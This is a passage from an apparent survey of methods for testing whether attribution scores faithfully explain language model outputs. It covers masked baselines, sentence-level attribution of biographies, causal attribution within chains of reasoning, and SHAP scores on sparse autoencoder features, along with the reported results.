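Random scores now come last on sufficiency, but no method dominates. Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, though this is only weak evidence that it is better. On Llama, its lead comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the scores are much larger than elsewhere. Over the other four datasets it averages 0.55, compared with 0.57 for attention weights and Value Zeroing. On Mistral it is only 0.003 ahead of DeepLIFT, and several methods do no better than random. Huang and Chan also used these metrics to choose the number of layers for each model and dataset.

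### Masks that the model has learned to read

The correction makes comparisons fairer, but the model still processes vectors of zeros, which it never saw in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that a removal test is valid only if training covered the altered inputs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to fill in randomly masked tokens, so the mask symbol came to represent missing information. They use this symbol as the baseline for integrated gradients.

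This is a good reason to prefer the mask to zeros for such a model. Developers can apply the same principle to an existing model by fine-tuning it on masked text, much as F-Fidelity does for images. However, Madsen and colleagues also say that the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask to the actual token, when it was trained only on the two ends and not on the blends between them. A model that has learned to fill in masks may also restore the missing word, as inpainting can restore a removed object.

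### Plausible text without the evidence

Removing whole sentences usually leaves readable text, but the model may replace the missing evidence from memory. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, tested this with short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. Their method trains a separate, smaller network, the interpreter, to select the prompt sentences behind a given output sentence. They then asked the model to write the biography again, either from the selected sentences alone or from the rest of the prompt. Another network judged how far the new text implied the original sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for Llama were:

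| Who or what selected the sentences | Selected sentences only | Selected sentences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained interpreter | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LIME, applied to sentences | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama itself, when asked | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random choice | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Removing the evidence lowered the score less than one might expect. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to models' ability to generate plausible text from what they learned in training. Part of the remaining score may also come from the judge, because the researchers discarded its "neutral" verdict and forced a choice between implied and contradicted. A biography that omits the fact could then still get a middling score.

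The effect is much larger when measured by how likely Llama was to produce the original sentence word for word, on a scale where the full prompt scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. Simple string matching did best on this measure. Llama scored 0.92 with only the matching facts and 0.20 without them. So the wording depended heavily on the prompt, even if the model could write something similar without it.

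The number of selected sentences also affects these comparisons. The random control selected few sentences, so keeping only those caused a large drop and removing them caused a small one. Huang and Chan found much the same problem in the soft metrics.

The interpreter's main advantage is that it needs fewer queries than LIME when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. LIME needed 1,000 queries per prompt, while the interpreter needed 20,000 for training and none afterwards.

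### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of their input. Suppose the prompt mentions 3 boxes of 4 pens, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" before answering 12. If we remove the sentence about the boxes but keep the calculation, the answer may stay just as likely. A score for the sentence's direct effect on the answer would then be close to zero, although the answer came from it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which deals with models that read images and text, therefore scores the effect of each token on every later one, so that users can follow evidence through the reasoning to the answer.

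*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) does this for larger units, such as sentences or reasoning steps. Its method, AttriCoT, removes each unit in turn and records the average log probability of the tokens in every later unit. One run of the model gives the effects on all later units, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. A linear regression then turns the results into scores. With the default removals and no penalty on the coefficients, each score is the fall in log probability when that unit is missing, as in occlusion. If the model repeats a result while checking its work, both copies can score near zero, because one remains when the other is removed. A version that takes more computation also removes pairs of units.

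Wei and colleagues tested four open reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT improved the area under a perturbation curve by up to 15–30%, depending on the model, over an earlier method that masks sentences. The improvement was larger over asking a model which steps mattered. But AttriCoT explains only the text that the model wrote. A step can be essential to that wording even if the model would have reached the same answer without it. Checking this requires generating new reasoning, which takes far more computation.

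The text may also reveal less than the model's activations about which reasoning steps are important. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict which steps were important. They found more information about this in the activations than in the words, even before the model had written the later steps. This doesn't show that the model uses the information.

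### Scoring features inside the model

Some researchers apply attribution methods to a model's internal features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. The model computes these features from the prompt, so a score for one of them doesn't show which words mattered.

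In one study, researchers trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features of GPT-2 Small, and scored the features with SHAP. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The correlation between the size of the SHAP scores and the size of these effects was 0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network. The correlations for direction were −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

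The intervention was on GPT-2, which may use the features differently from the classifiers, so the test doesn't show that SHAP explained the classifiers wrongly. Averaging the SHAP scores may also explain the poor result for direction. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average value in the test sentences and its average value in the background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of that difference is largely chance. The weights themselves had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

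Scores for individual sentences matched the direction better than averaged scores did, though still weakly. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 pairs of sentences to test whether the scores identified the features that changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, single-sentence SHAP reached 0.79 when the edit added sentiment and 0.52 when it deleted a sentiment word.
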